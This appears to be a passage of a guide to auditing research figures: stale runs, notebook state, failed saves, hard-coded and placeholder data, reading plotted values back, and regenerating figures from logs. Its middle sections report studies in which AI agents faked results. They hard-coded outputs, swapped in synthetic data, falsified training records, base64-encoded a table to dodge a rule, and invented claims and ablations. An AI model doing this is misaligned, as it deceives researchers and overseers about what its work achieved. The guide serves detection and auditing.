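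Choosing the latest run by name can also select stale data. Since `run_9` sorts after `run_10`, a script that takes the last name in the list will keep using run 9. Folder names that start with the day cause the same problem, since `30-11-2026` sorts after `02-12-2026`.

A script that applies the rule to each model separately can also combine a new baseline with an old filtered-data model. Both lines then show real results, but they may come from different sets of requests.

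The code contains the rule but not the file it chose, so reading the script won't reveal which run is in the figure. It is safer to name the run and check it:

```python
run_id = "2026-12-02-b"
rates = pd.read_csv(f"runs/{run_id}/rates.csv")
if set(rates["run_id"]) != {run_id}:
    raise ValueError("the results table is from another run")
# ... draw the figure ...
fig.savefig("rates.png", metadata={"Source": run_id})
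```

The last line stores the identifier inside the PNG file, where an auditor can read it. A screenshot of the figure won't contain it, so the identifier should also be in the plotting script's log or in a note beside the image.

### Variables left in memory

A Jupyter notebook consists of code cells that share memory. Suppose the second cell loads the first run's table into the variable `rates`, and the fifth cell plots `rates`. If the researcher changes the path in the second cell to the new run but reruns only the fifth, `rates` still holds the old values. The saved notebook then shows the new path above a figure of the old data.

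Jupyter prints a number beside each cell to show the order in which the cells last ran. After a clean run from top to bottom, the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Gaps or a jumbled order mean somebody ran cells more than once or out of sequence, which is common and often harmless. Orderly numbers don't prove the figure is current, because editing a cell without rerunning it leaves its number unchanged.

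A variable also stays in memory after the researcher deletes the cell that created it, so the figure still works until the next restart, when Python reports that the name doesn't exist. Restarting the notebook and running every cell in order exposes both faults. AI models that work in a long-running Python session can make the same mistakes, and the session may leave no numbered cells to inspect.

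Matplotlib's `pyplot` interface keeps figures in memory too. If a script calls `plt.plot` for the baseline, saves the image, and then calls `plt.plot` for the filtered-data model without starting a new figure, the second image contains both lines.

### Failed saves

If the plotting script crashes before it reaches `savefig`, the image from the previous run stays in the folder under the same name. The paper then compiles with the old image, without an error. A script that draws six figures and crashes on the fourth leaves three new images and three old ones, so the paper mixes figures from two runs.

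The command `python plot.py; pdflatex paper.tex` can hide the crash because it builds the paper even if the plotting fails. With `&&` in place of the semicolon, `pdflatex` runs only if the script succeeds. A script can also succeed but save to the wrong place. If it writes to `figures/rates.png` and somebody runs it from a different folder, the new image goes under that folder and the paper keeps the old one.

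The code is correct in both cases, and the evidence is in the file times: either the image is older than the results table, or two images have the same name but different dates. Any error message will be in the terminal output. Deleting the old image before running the script makes a failed save obvious.

### Old results in published papers

People also produce results that no longer match their code. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) tested Artisan, an AI agent that writes a script to reproduce a table from a paper's published code and data. They used 60 tables from 23 software-engineering papers published in 2024. Reviewers had already given every paper's code and data a badge for reusability.

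Baek and Pradel found 20 tables, in 13 of the 23 papers, that did not match the published code or data. For nine of the tables, the public version of the code or data differed from the version used for the paper. Five contained transcription errors, four contained rounding errors, and two had errors in the published code or data.

Pradel and a colleague wrote one of the affected papers. Rerunning its notebook changed values in three tables, for instance from 33.8 to 36.2 in one and from −10.41 to −99.78 in another. The nine mismatched versions seem to come from stale files, but Baek and Pradel don't report which version was older. The 23 papers aren't typical, since the selection left out any whose results were too slow or difficult to reproduce. Papers with poorly organised files may do worse.

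### Numbers typed into the script

Suppose a researcher pastes the first run's results into a chat with an AI model and asks for a figure. A week later, after retraining, the researcher asks in the same chat for a version with larger text. The model may reuse the numbers from the earlier message:

```python
steps = [0, 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000]
filtered = [18.0, 13.6, 11.8, 10.8, 10.2]
```

When a plotting script contains hard-coded results, the log, results table and image can all look up to date by their file times, even though the script never read the log or the table. The signs are a list of results in the code and no call that loads a file. The list has no run identifier to check, so the quickest test is to compare it with the current table.

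Typed numbers can also contain transcription errors. Those that Baek and Pradel found include two in tables, where 0.15 became 1.15 and 29 became 28. The same kind of error in a plotting script would move a point.

Many numbers typed into a script are legitimate, such as axis limits or the total of 500 requests. A score quoted from another paper may have no data file, so a comment citing its source is enough. A program that searches scripts for numbers will therefore raise many false alarms, and it can also miss real cases. While developing Artisan, Baek and Pradel saw an agent convert the expected table into base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and decode it when the script ran. The agent wrote in its notes that it did this because the instructions forbade putting the table's text directly in the script.

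### Placeholder data

A model that writes a plotting script before the data exist may add a fallback so that the script runs anyway:

```python
try:
    filtered = pd.read_csv("results/filtered.csv")["rate"]
except Exception:
    filtered = [18.0, 12.5, 9.5, 8.5, 8.0]   # example values
```

If somebody later renames the file, or a column in it, the script plots the example values without raising an error. File times don't reveal this because the script saves a new image on every run. The signs are in the code, such as an `except` block that assigns data, a call to `np.random`, or a name like "dummy", "mock" or "sample". Random placeholder data may also change between runs, which is a useful warning, unless the script fixes the random seed. A run identifier in every row of the results table helps too, since invented values usually have none.

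A less obvious fallback is a default of zero. The expression `results.get(model, 0)` returns 0 if the model isn't in the results, and `fillna(0)` replaces missing values in a table with 0. A false zero on an accuracy chart looks bad enough that somebody will investigate, but on a chart of harmful requests obeyed, it makes the untested model look perfectly safe.

The remedy is to delete the fallback and let the script crash. If the layout has to be ready before the data, the script can print "PLACEHOLDER" across the figure in large letters.

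### Agents that invent results when an experiment fails

Several studies have found AI agents inventing or copying results, but they don't show how often this happens in everyday plotting. Their tasks were difficult research problems, often with broken software and a time limit. A model that only has to plot a finished table meets fewer obstacles and has fewer occasions to make up numbers. The studies also rarely separate stale files from other faults.

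The example closest to plotting is *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026), which gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the numbers. It tested six combinations of model and agent program: GPT-5.3-Codex in two programs, and Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax 2.7 and GLM-5 in one. Each combination attempted every task three times. The best scored 92% for delivering the required outputs but only 21% for the accuracy of its data, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

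In one task, the agent had to simulate a quantum system by sweeping back and forth along it and refining the result each time. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the sweeps only repeated the warm-up stage. The figure scripts didn't use the simulation's output and instead drew exponential decay curves from constants in the code. The output files had the correct format, but several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. An auditor could have detected this without knowing any physics by checking where the figure scripts got their data.

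Qiu and colleagues saw invented data "in several tasks" but give no count. In these cases, the agent wrote plausible code, ran into errors or slow calculations, and produced the output files by a shortcut instead of finding the cause. The instructions explicitly forbade hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from early instructions during long tasks, which fits what they saw, but they didn't test it separately.

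*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) describes one such case minute by minute. In each of the benchmark's 48 tasks, an agent must improve on a published machine-learning result using the original code. In this run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to improve a model that predicts a molecular property with an average error of 0.065. For more than four hours, the agent struggled with missing libraries, mismatched data and timeouts, until even loading the PyTorch library failed.

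The agent then generated random inputs and random target values centred on 0.065, the error it was supposed to beat. It reported an average error of 0.0264 on this invented data as a 59% improvement. A program that always answered 0.065 would have done better, with an average error of about 0.016, because the targets had a standard deviation of 0.02.

The script also falsified its own records. It raised the count of training batches to at least 55 and padded the saved model with random numbers to make the file larger. If the training loss had fallen by less than 0.05, it replaced the last recorded loss with a value 0.1 below the first. A plot of those losses would match the saved record exactly but show a false improvement.

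The execution log shows the problem with the run. Two earlier attempts had each timed out after 30 minutes, but the final script's result appeared less than a minute after the agent said it would stop using PyTorch.

An automated audit flagged many other runs. With the same agent program, it flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs, compared with 10.9% and 9.4% for GPT-5. Moukpe and colleagues also built their own agent program, which searches through several possible solutions and analyses its failures, and the audit flagged none of its runs with either model. They didn't test which part of the design made the difference or measure how often the audit was wrong.

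These percentages cover more than invented data. The table shows the labels given to 45 flagged runs, some of which received more than one.

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Replaced the dataset with synthetic data | 23 |
| Replaced the required model with a much simpler one | 15 |
| Hard-coded the result | 12 |
| Altered records to pass automatic checks | 8 |
| Built the baseline's value into synthetic data | 4 |

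The percentages imply about 140 flagged runs, and the paper doesn't explain why the table covers only 45. Some of the hard-coded results came from fallbacks like the one above. If the evaluation failed, the code returned the baseline's error of 0.065. The new method would then tie exactly with the baseline on a chart, so exact ties are worth investigating.

Technical failures preceded the gaming in 89% of cases. Without the corresponding figure for runs without gaming, this doesn't show that failures make models more likely to invent data. Both models date from 2025.

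*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested even older models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 461 tasks come from 51 machine-learning papers. A monitor checked the agents' logs for fake, hard-coded or placeholder data, and the average score on the monitor's check alone was 20.6%. An agent also failed this check if it opened the original paper or switched to another version of the code, so the 79% failure rate may include runs with no faked data. Kon and colleagues note that a mock implementation can run without errors, so a script that finishes successfully may still have produced no real results.

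### Audits for hard-coded and copied results

An audit in social science gives a lower figure for a narrower fault. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the tables of 48 papers from the original data and a description of the methods. They tested seven combinations of model and agent program, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. GPT-5.4-mini then checked the scripts for statistical results that had been typed in rather than calculated from the data.

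The auditing model classed 293 of the 335 runs as clean and 42 (12.5%) as not clean. Those 42 range up to severe hard-coding and may include runs with too few files to judge, so the share with confirmed hard-coding could be smaller. But the model may also have missed cases.

Hard-coding didn't seem to improve the agents' grades. Runs without it averaged 3.03 out of 5, and runs with it averaged 2.55. One likely reason is that Kohler and colleagues had hidden the published results, so the agents had no correct numbers to type in. In preliminary versions where the agents could see the results, they often copied them. Everyday plotting is more like those preliminary versions, because earlier results are often in the chat or the project folder.

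Copying was also a problem for Artisan. Baek and Pradel replaced the digits in each target table with question marks, but the results were often available elsewhere. They had GPT-5-mini review how each script obtained its numbers and send back any script that merely copied them. With this review, 2 of the 60 final scripts written by GPT-5.1 copied existing results, compared with 21 without it.

Baek and Pradel sorted a sample of 30 copied scripts by where the numbers came from:

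| Source of the copied numbers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Results files supplied with the code | 12 |
| The paper's PDF, converted to text | 7 |
| Outputs saved in Jupyter notebooks | 7 |
| Other passages in the paper | 3 |
| A preprint found online | 1 |

In 19 of the 30 cases, the script took its numbers from saved results files or notebook outputs. A search for typed numbers could miss these scripts. A comparison with the published table could also miss them, because the values would match. Only tracing the file back to the raw log would show that the script hadn't recalculated anything.

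The reviewing model caught 27 of the 30 copied scripts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 60 genuine ones. One of those genuine scripts ran a full analysis in R and then copied the file that the analysis had just written. The reviewer couldn't run the code and mistook the new file for an old one. A person reading the script could make the same mistake, since the line that copies a file is the same whether the file is new or old.

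### Training an agent to run the experiment

Falck and colleagues tried to train an agent to recreate results figures by running the experiments behind them. Their agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that delegates its coding to Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5. They removed 310 results figures from 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science, and made each missing figure a separate task. For each task, the agent gets the rest of the paper, 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 graphics processor. It has to run the experiment, usually on a smaller scale.

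A judge that compared only the pictures would reward cheating. A script with typed values could copy the original curve perfectly, while an honest small experiment might give a rougher one. Faraday's judge, also Codex with GPT-5.5, therefore inspects the code and the record of the agent's work and can run the code again. It scores five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
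- whether the experiment really implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent acted with integrity

The final score is the average of the five. A fake that scored 1 for resemblance and 0 for everything else would get 0.2.

Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, the field it trained on, and on 60% of the AI-for-science tasks held back for testing. In a qualitative comparison of individual runs, Falck and colleagues found that Faraday implemented the mechanism behind a paper's claim, while the other models were more inclined to hard-code the outputs. Faraday also avoided shortcuts that would have made its results look better. The comparison didn't measure how often any of the models hard-coded outputs.

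The judge's preferences may explain part of Faraday's lead, because training rewarded Faraday for high scores from the same judge. Falck and colleagues checked the scores against 117 rankings by 20 people who held or were working towards a PhD. These experts also preferred Faraday, but on runs where the judge had already favoured it.

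## Reading plotted values back and comparing them with tables

An auditor can find many of the faults described so far by recovering values from the finished figure and comparing them with the results table. The auditor can read the values by eye, digitise the image, or extract them from the figure object or a vector file. These methods differ widely in accuracy and in the effort they require.

### Reading by eye

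Spot-reading means reading a few values off the rendered image and comparing them with the source data. If the harmful-requests figure has a tick every 5 percentage points, a reader who can judge a marker's position to within a fifth of the gap between ticks can read its value to within 1 percentage point. That is precise enough to tell 11.4% from 8.2%, and so to catch a swapped legend. It is just precise enough to catch the false 6.6% from the first section, but not to tell 8.6% from 8.2%.

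Guide lines make the readings more precise. For *Are COPD self-management mobile applications effective?*, a review of apps for people with a chronic lung disease, two researchers pasted screenshots of graphs into Microsoft Paint and drew a horizontal line from each point to the axis. They divided the axis into smaller and smaller steps until they could read a value to one decimal place. They worked separately and reassessed any graph on which they disagreed.

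However, measuring by hand is slow. Cramond, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2019), in *The development and evaluation of an online application*, asked ten people to extract data from 23 graphs, once with their usual method and once with a tool built on WebPlotDigitizer, a free program for digitising graphs. The researchers knew the true values because they had drawn the graphs from invented numbers. Six participants normally used an on-screen ruler or Adobe Acrobat's measuring tool. The new tool saved about six minutes per graph on average and gave substantially more accurate readings. Two participants already used WebPlotDigitizer, so the gain over a ruler alone was probably larger.

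### Digitising the image

To digitise a graph, the auditor clicks on two ticks on each axis, types in their values, and then clicks on the data points. The digitising program converts pixel positions into values with the formulas in the section on logarithmic axes, so the auditor has to specify which axes are logarithmic.

Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, tested WebPlotDigitizer on 43 published time-series graphs for which they also had the data. Four people digitised every graph after about an hour of training. The vertical values they extracted were very accurate. When the researchers fitted a line for each graph relating these values to the originals, each person's median slope was between 0.996 and 0.999, where 1 would mean no error in scale.

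Horizontal positions were much less reliable. Depending on the person, 4 to 15 of the 43 graphs (9% to 35%) had an error of at least half a time period. Of the 41 errors this large, 24 occurred in graphs whose ticks didn't line up with the data points. A horizontal error matters most where a line is steep. In the harmful-requests figure, the baseline falls from 18.0% to 14.2% between steps 0 and 1000, so someone who aims for step 1000 but clicks at step 500 reads 16.1%. At step 4000 the line is almost flat, and the same error changes the reading by only 0.2 points.

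Other mistakes came from clicking on the wrong series or missing points, mostly in graphs that drew lines without markers. In two graphs, the axis left out a time point between its ends, so the program's even spacing was wrong. One digitised series lacked a value because the published axis ended below it, a fault in the figure that the digitising revealed.

One of the four people timed the work and averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds per graph, ranging from under 2 minutes to over 16. The median series had 40 points. A spot-check of three or four points should take less time, although setting up the axes takes the same time regardless of the number of points.

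Other tests show similar accuracy. *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* reports that 80 values digitised from the researchers' own earlier papers deviated from the real measurements by an average of 0.85%. On a rate of 8.2%, that is 0.07 percentage points, or between one and two pixels in the example figure. Error bars seem harder to read. In an earlier study that Turner and colleagues summarise, six people digitised 26 bar charts and two scatter plots. Their agreement with the original data, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was above 0.99 for the main values and above 0.92 for the standard errors.

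Some evaluations measure agreement with human readers instead of accuracy. *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data* tests an automatic method on 28 bar charts and treats the average of two people's WebPlotDigitizer readings as the true values. Such a test can't detect an error that both people made.

### Extracting values from the figure object

If the auditor can run the plotting script, they can read the exact numbers from the figure object instead of measuring the plot. The code below goes at the end of the script, where `ax` is the panel that contains the lines. It compares each line with the rows for the model named in its label.

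```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

names = {"Baseline": "baseline", "Filtered data": "filtered"}
table = pd.read_csv("results/rates.csv")   # columns: model, step, rate

missing = set(names)
for line in ax.get_lines():
    label = line.get_label()
    if label not in names:
        print("Unexpected line:", label)
        continue
    missing.discard(label)
    x, y = line.get_data(orig=False)
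    rows = table[table["model"] == names[label]].sort_values("step")
    same = (len(x) == len(rows)
            and np.allclose(x, rows["step"])
            and np.allclose(y, rows["rate"], rtol=0, atol=1e-6))
    print(label, y.tolist(), "OK" if same else "DIFFERS")
print("Missing:", missing)
```

With `orig=False`, the code reads the numbers that Matplotlib draws. If the training steps were passed as text, Matplotlib returns them as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they fail the comparison. If the script gave the legend a typed list of names, the lines have automatic labels such as `_child0`, so the code reports two unexpected lines and two missing ones. The code also reports a horizontal reference line as unexpected, which is a harmless false alarm.

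The auditor should write the `names` dictionary independently. If the check imports it from the plotting script and the names there are swapped, the check repeats the mistake and passes. The code checks only the lines' labels and values, so `ax.get_ylabel()`, `ax.get_ylim()` and `ax.get_yscale()` are worth printing too. For a simple bar chart, `[bar.get_height() for bar in ax.patches]` returns the heights.

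### Extracting values from a vector file

Someone who has only the published paper may still be able to get nearly exact values, because PDF and SVG files can store a line as a list of coordinates instead of pixels. If the figure stays sharp at high zoom, it is probably a vector graphic, and a program such as Inkscape can open it and show the coordinates. For example, an SVG, where heights are measured from the top down, might have the 0% tick at 300, the 20% tick at 50, and the last point of a line at 197.5. The point is then 102.5 units above the 0% tick, and the ticks are 250 units apart, so its value is 102.5/250 × 20% = 8.2%.

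Matplotlib writes SVG coordinates with up to six decimal places, so rounding is negligible. But by default it simplifies lines with 128 or more points by dropping points that make no visible difference, so a long training curve may have fewer points in the file than in the data. It also turns text into shapes unless `svg.fonttype` is set to `"none"`. Calling `line.set_gid("baseline")` gives a line an identifier that a program can look up.

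The table summarises the methods for the harmful-requests figure. The errors for reading by eye and digitising are rough estimates.

| Method | Needs | Likely error | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by eye | Image | 1 point | Seconds per value |
| Digitising | Image and two known ticks per axis | 0.05 to 0.1 points | A few minutes per graph |
| Vector file | PDF or SVG with the original shapes | Negligible | Several minutes, or a short program |
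| Figure object | Plotting script and its data | None | Seconds, once the check exists |

### Which points to read

When each reading takes effort, a few well-chosen points are more useful than many arbitrary ones.

- **One point per series, where the series differ.** This catches swapped names.
- **The first and last points.** Smoothing and clipping often distort these.
- **The highest and lowest values.** A wrong unit or a smoothed spike shows up here.
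- **Both sides of any crossing.** If one model is ahead at step 2000 and the other at step 3000, reading both lines at both steps confirms which one overtook the other.
- **Every value that the text relies on.** If the abstract mentions 8.2%, somebody should find 8.2% in the figure.

In the harmful-requests figure, these points overlap, so three readings are enough: the shared 18.0% at step 0 and the two rates at step 4000. The six values in between remain unchecked.

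### How many random checks are enough

In a figure with hundreds of points, an auditor can also check some at random. Suppose a share f of the points is wrong. A randomly chosen point is then correct with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen points are all correct with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the checks catch at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of points wrong | Ten checks | 29 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
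|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 95% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 99.8% | 14 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f when f is small. The formula also implies that if 29 random checks find no errors, up to about 10% of the points could still be wrong.

The formula allows the same point to be picked twice, which hardly matters in a large figure but does in a small one. If one of ten values is wrong, reading five different values finds it half the time, whereas the formula gives 41%. With only ten values, it is easier to check them all.

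The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong value. If half of the errors are too small to notice, a true error rate of 10% is effectively 5%, and the chance of catching at least one error in ten checks drops from 65% to 40%.

The formula also holds when errors come in groups, but then there is usually a better method. Suppose a figure has ten series of equal length, and all the values in one of them are wrong because they came from a stale file. Ten points chosen at random have a 65% chance of including at least one from that series, while choosing one point from each series is certain to include it. Random checks are better suited to isolated mistakes, such as typing errors in a list of numbers.

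A swapped legend is easiest to detect in a figure with two series, because every point is wrong wherever the series differ. In the example, the swap affects eight of the ten values, so a single random reading has an 80% chance of exposing it. A reading at step 4000 always exposes it, provided the reading error is less than half the gap of 3.2 points. If two of ten series have exchanged names, one reading may easily land on a correctly labeled series. Nine readings on nine different series are enough to check all ten labels, since only one name remains for the last line.

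### Setting the tolerance

Before taking any readings, the auditor should decide how large a difference to accept, because a mismatch is tempting to explain away afterwards. The tolerance for a digitised value consists of the reading error and the rounding in the table.

In the example, one pixel represents 0.05 percentage points. Matplotlib's default line is about two pixels thick at its default resolution, so the centre is uncertain by about one pixel, and the click may be off by another. Together, these give a reading error of 0.1 points. A table with one decimal place adds a rounding error of up to 0.05 points. The total tolerance is 0.15 points, so a reading between 8.05% and 8.35% agrees with 8.2%. The false 6.6% is far outside this range, and so is 8.6%.

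A misplaced tick adds another error that grows along the axis. If the auditor calibrates on the 0% and 20% ticks and marks the upper one a pixel too low, a true value of 18.0% reads as 18.05%. With the 0% and 5% ticks, which are only 100 pixels apart, the same mistake gives 18.18%. The outermost ticks are therefore the best ones to use, and Turner and colleagues instructed their extractors to use them. On a log axis, the tolerance is a percentage of the value instead of a fixed number of points.

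Rounding can also make correct numbers seem inconsistent. Suppose two averages are 11.44% and 8.16%. The table shows 11.4% and 8.2%, which differ by 3.2 points, but the text may correctly report 3.3 because the unrounded difference is 3.28. Rounding two values to one decimal place can shift their difference by up to 0.1, so auditors should check such discrepancies against the unrounded values.

Values read from the figure object need almost no tolerance. The `1e-6` in the code allows for tiny differences in how computers store decimals. A relative tolerance of 10% would be a serious mistake there because it would accept 8.6% in place of 8.2%.

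### Comparing the figure, table, caption and text

Suppose the laboratory's paper contains this sentence: "Filtering reduced the share of requests obeyed by 28%, from 11.4% to 8.2%." To check it, an auditor finds both rates in the table, reads both plotted lines at step 4000, and confirms that the drop of 3.2 points is 28% of 11.4. Names and conditions have to match too, so the caption should refer to the same 500 requests and the same two models.

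Turner and colleagues found mismatches between figures and data by accident. Of the 60 series they had data for and might have included in their study, they excluded three (5%) because the data didn't match the published graph, and another three because of errors in the data. It isn't clear whether the graph or the supplied data was wrong in each mismatch, and researchers who share data may be more careful than average, so the 5% is only a rough indication of how common the problem is.

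The text can also go beyond what the figure contains. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually specific examples. Their system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code, runs experiments until it beats the paper's results, and writes a new paper. Its coding and writing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well out of date. The researchers compared three of the system's papers with the code and results and printed their comments in the margins.

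Two of the papers are about recognising images that don't belong to any of a model's classes, and the third is about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. All three use AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups (50% is chance and 100% is perfect).

| What the agent wrote | What the figure or table contains |
|---|---|
| The new method changes the score distributions dramatically | A difference that is hard to see, with an AUROC of 70.0% against 68.4% |
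| The new method separates known from unknown images better than the older method, LoCoOp | Only the new method |
| One way of weighting image regions (softmax) works better than another (sigmoid) | Only softmax |
| A learned background prompt works better than a fixed one | Only the learned prompt |
| The groups overlap moderately on two sets of scene images | No plots for either set |
| Results improve consistently on all datasets | A fall in AUROC from 93.1% to 91.5% on one dataset |

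Checking numbers would not have exposed the three faults in which a figure shows only one side of a comparison. An auditor would have to check that the figure shows both sides. One caption contains a clue, because it describes a comparison of learned and fixed prompts and then adds "(learnable version shown)". Bold type can also mislead. In one table the agent bolded its default setting, which had an error rate of 29.75%, although another setting had a lower rate of 29.50%.

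The system already had safeguards against such mistakes. It converted the results of its ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. It also had the agent check the draft against the result files and a vision model's descriptions of the figures. The tables were apparently easier for the agent to reproduce accurately than to interpret.

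Miyai and colleagues don't report how often unsupported claims occurred. The three papers aren't a random sample, because one of the researchers chose the paper that looked best out of six on each topic. For one topic, an AI reviewer gave higher scores to two of the papers the researcher passed over, even though they contained more invented numbers and claims.

### When the figure and table share an error

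A figure and a table made from the same wrong file will agree. The false 6.6% from the first section, for example, is in both the results table and the figure object, and an auditor who digitises the plot will read 6.6% too. The same happens when the results table is stale. In both cases, all the comparisons in this section pass, however many points the auditor reads.

The Jr. AI Scientist papers contain similar errors that a reader couldn't detect. One table reports an AUROC of 92.1% for the method without its "adaptive scheduling", a gradual change in the training settings, and the text repeats the number. But the experiment had reversed the schedule instead of removing it. The same paper describes its results as averages over three random seeds and gives confidence intervals, although the system had run the experiment only once.

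By contrast, an AI reviewer noticed the false claim of consistent improvements in an earlier version of the other image paper, because the table contradicted it. Miyai and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't detect a discrepancy between a paper and the actual results if they see only the paper. During development, when an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the writing agent often invented them, and the paper's review score went up.

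Repeated values in a table sometimes indicate that two rows describe the same experiment. In one paper, removing a component called "spatial correlation" left both scores exactly the same, at 91.89% and 29.75%, because the original code had never used the component. The agent misinterpreted the unchanged scores as a finding about the method.

### When the library draws the figure wrongly

The figure object can also be correct while the image is wrong, because plotting libraries have bugs. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a histogram of 20 students' scores to illustrate the steps in plotting. Matplotlib first counts the scores and creates five rectangles with heights of 2, 7, 5, 4 and 2. A separate component, the backend, then draws the rectangles, and a bug can affect either step.

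Lu and colleagues examined 564 bugs that people had reported over two years, from September 2021, in five popular libraries. Matplotlib accounted for 258 of them. In 199 cases the program crashed, which at least tells the user that something is wrong. In 225 cases (40%), the library produced an incorrect or inaccurate plot:

| Fault in the plot | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Missing element, such as a legend or label | 52 |
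| Element in the wrong place | 49 |
| Wrong shape | 31 |
| Wrong colour | 28 |
| Element that should not be there | 19 |
| Wrong scaling | 18 |
| Wrong or badly formatted text | 17 |
| Wrong path of a curve | 11 |

A bug in ggplot2, an R library, caused many hexagons to appear light blue instead of dark in a heat map of 53,940 diamonds by price and weight. The map therefore showed the wrong combinations of price and weight as common. After the developers fixed the bug, only five light hexagons remained. With so many diamonds, a user would have been unlikely to notice the error by eye. In another example, a scaling bug removed a peak from a graph.

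Whether checking the figure object finds such a bug depends on where the bug occurs. Wrong calculations of positions, sizes or other properties were the most common cause, accounting for 145 of the 564 bugs. If such a mistake gives a bar the wrong height, reading the height from the figure object will reveal it. But for a line, the code above compares the values before they are converted to positions on the page, so it would miss a mistake in the conversion. The choice of backend triggered 36 of the 407 crashes and wrong plots that Lu and colleagues had instructions to reproduce. In these cases the figure object may be correct.

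These numbers don't measure how often library bugs make figures wrong. The study includes only bugs that developers have fixed, and many required unusual settings or data. For an ordinary line chart, a mistake in the plotting script is much more likely than a library bug.

Library developers often test for such bugs by comparing a new image with a stored one that a person has approved. They also draw the same figure in two ways and check that the images match, although Lu and colleagues point out that both could be wrong. An auditor can make the second kind of check by saving the figure as both a PNG and a PDF, since Matplotlib uses different backends for the two formats. A difference between them indicates a fault, but a bug in the code the backends share will affect both. It is therefore worth reading at least one value per series from the final image, preferably the one in the paper, even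 after the figure object has passed.

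## Regenerating a figure from the raw logs

If a figure and its results table share an error, comparing them won't expose it. The auditor has to recalculate the plotted values from the raw log. This takes longer than spot-reading and requires access to the log, but it doesn't require retraining any models.

### The procedure

The steps below use the harmful-requests example. Their order matters because each step removes one way an old mistake could carry over into the new figure.

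1. List the runs that should be in the figure, using the caption, the text and the experiment's configuration. In the example, these are the baseline and the filtered-data model from the second training run. If the auditor copies the list from the plotting script, a script that reads the wrong run will seem correct.
2. Fetch the complete logs. Charts and default downloads from experiment trackers may contain only a sample of the points. Then count the lines. The example should have 5,000, and any missing or repeated lines need an explanation.
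3. Start in an empty directory and copy only the raw logs into it, so that the new code can't pick up a stale file by accident.
4. Recompute the plotted values with separately written code.
5. Compare the new values with those in the original figure, matching them by model and training step.
6. Compare the images.

For the fourth step, a short script is often enough. This one assumes that each line of the log also identifies the request:

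```python
import json
from collections import defaultdict

verdicts = defaultdict(dict)
with open("eval.jsonl") as log:
    for line in log:
        r = json.loads(line)
        verdicts[r["model"], r["step"]][r["request_id"]] = r["obeyed"]

for (model, step), answers in sorted(verdicts.items()):
    obeyed, total = sum(answers.values()), len(answers)
    print(model, step, obeyed, total, 100 * obeyed / total)
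```

The script keeps one verdict per request, so a line that a restarted run wrote twice counts only once. It also prints the number of requests it found. For the interrupted test in the first section, it prints 33 of 400 and a rate of 8.25%, while the results table has 6.6%. (Whether 8.25% belongs in the figure is another question, since the 100 missing requests may have been harder or easier than the rest.)

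If the two sets of values disagree, either script may be wrong. Counting the verdicts for one disputed point by hand, for example by filtering the log in a spreadsheet, usually shows which. Error bars may differ slightly but harmlessly if the script calculates them by random resampling without a fixed seed.

The auditor compares the images last, because they can differ even when the numbers agree. A new font or colour is harmless, but an undisclosed log scale or a truncated axis can mislead readers, and recomputing the values won't reveal either.

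### What rerunning the original script shows

Running the original script again is easier than writing a new one, but it tests much less. A script that divides 33 by 500 will get 6.6% every time, whether or not those are the right numbers. If the rerun produces the same figure, the current code and files can produce it, which rules out an image edited by hand or drawn with a lost version of the code. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) notes that people can reproduce incorrect results, and that a result may be correct even if others fail to reproduce it.

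Reruns often fail before they produce anything to compare. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) tried to rerun 863,878 notebooks from GitHub for *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*. Only 24% ran without errors, and 4% gave the same results as the saved version. Missing software packages stopped 29% of the notebooks, undefined variables 15%, and missing or unreadable files 13%. Many of the notebooks were probably coursework that nobody meant to preserve. In a later study, the same group raised the share with matching results from 4.9% to 15.0% by trying different cell orders.

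Notebooks behind published research did only somewhat better. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) reran 10,388 notebooks after installing the software they required. Of these, 1,203 (12%) finished without errors, and 879 (8%) gave results identical to the originals. Only one of the 324 notebooks that finished with different results listed its software in a standard file, compared with at least 353 of the 879 with identical results. Samuel and Mietchen suspect that the rest of the 324 ran with different software versions from the originals.

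Most of the notebooks crashed, so these percentages don't measure how many results were wrong. AI agents can now repair many such crashes, but an agent may get a script to run by removing the part that fails. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tests AI repairs on 130 broken versions of five working analyses, and guards against this by counting a repair as successful only if the output matches the known results.

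### When a second script repeats the mistake

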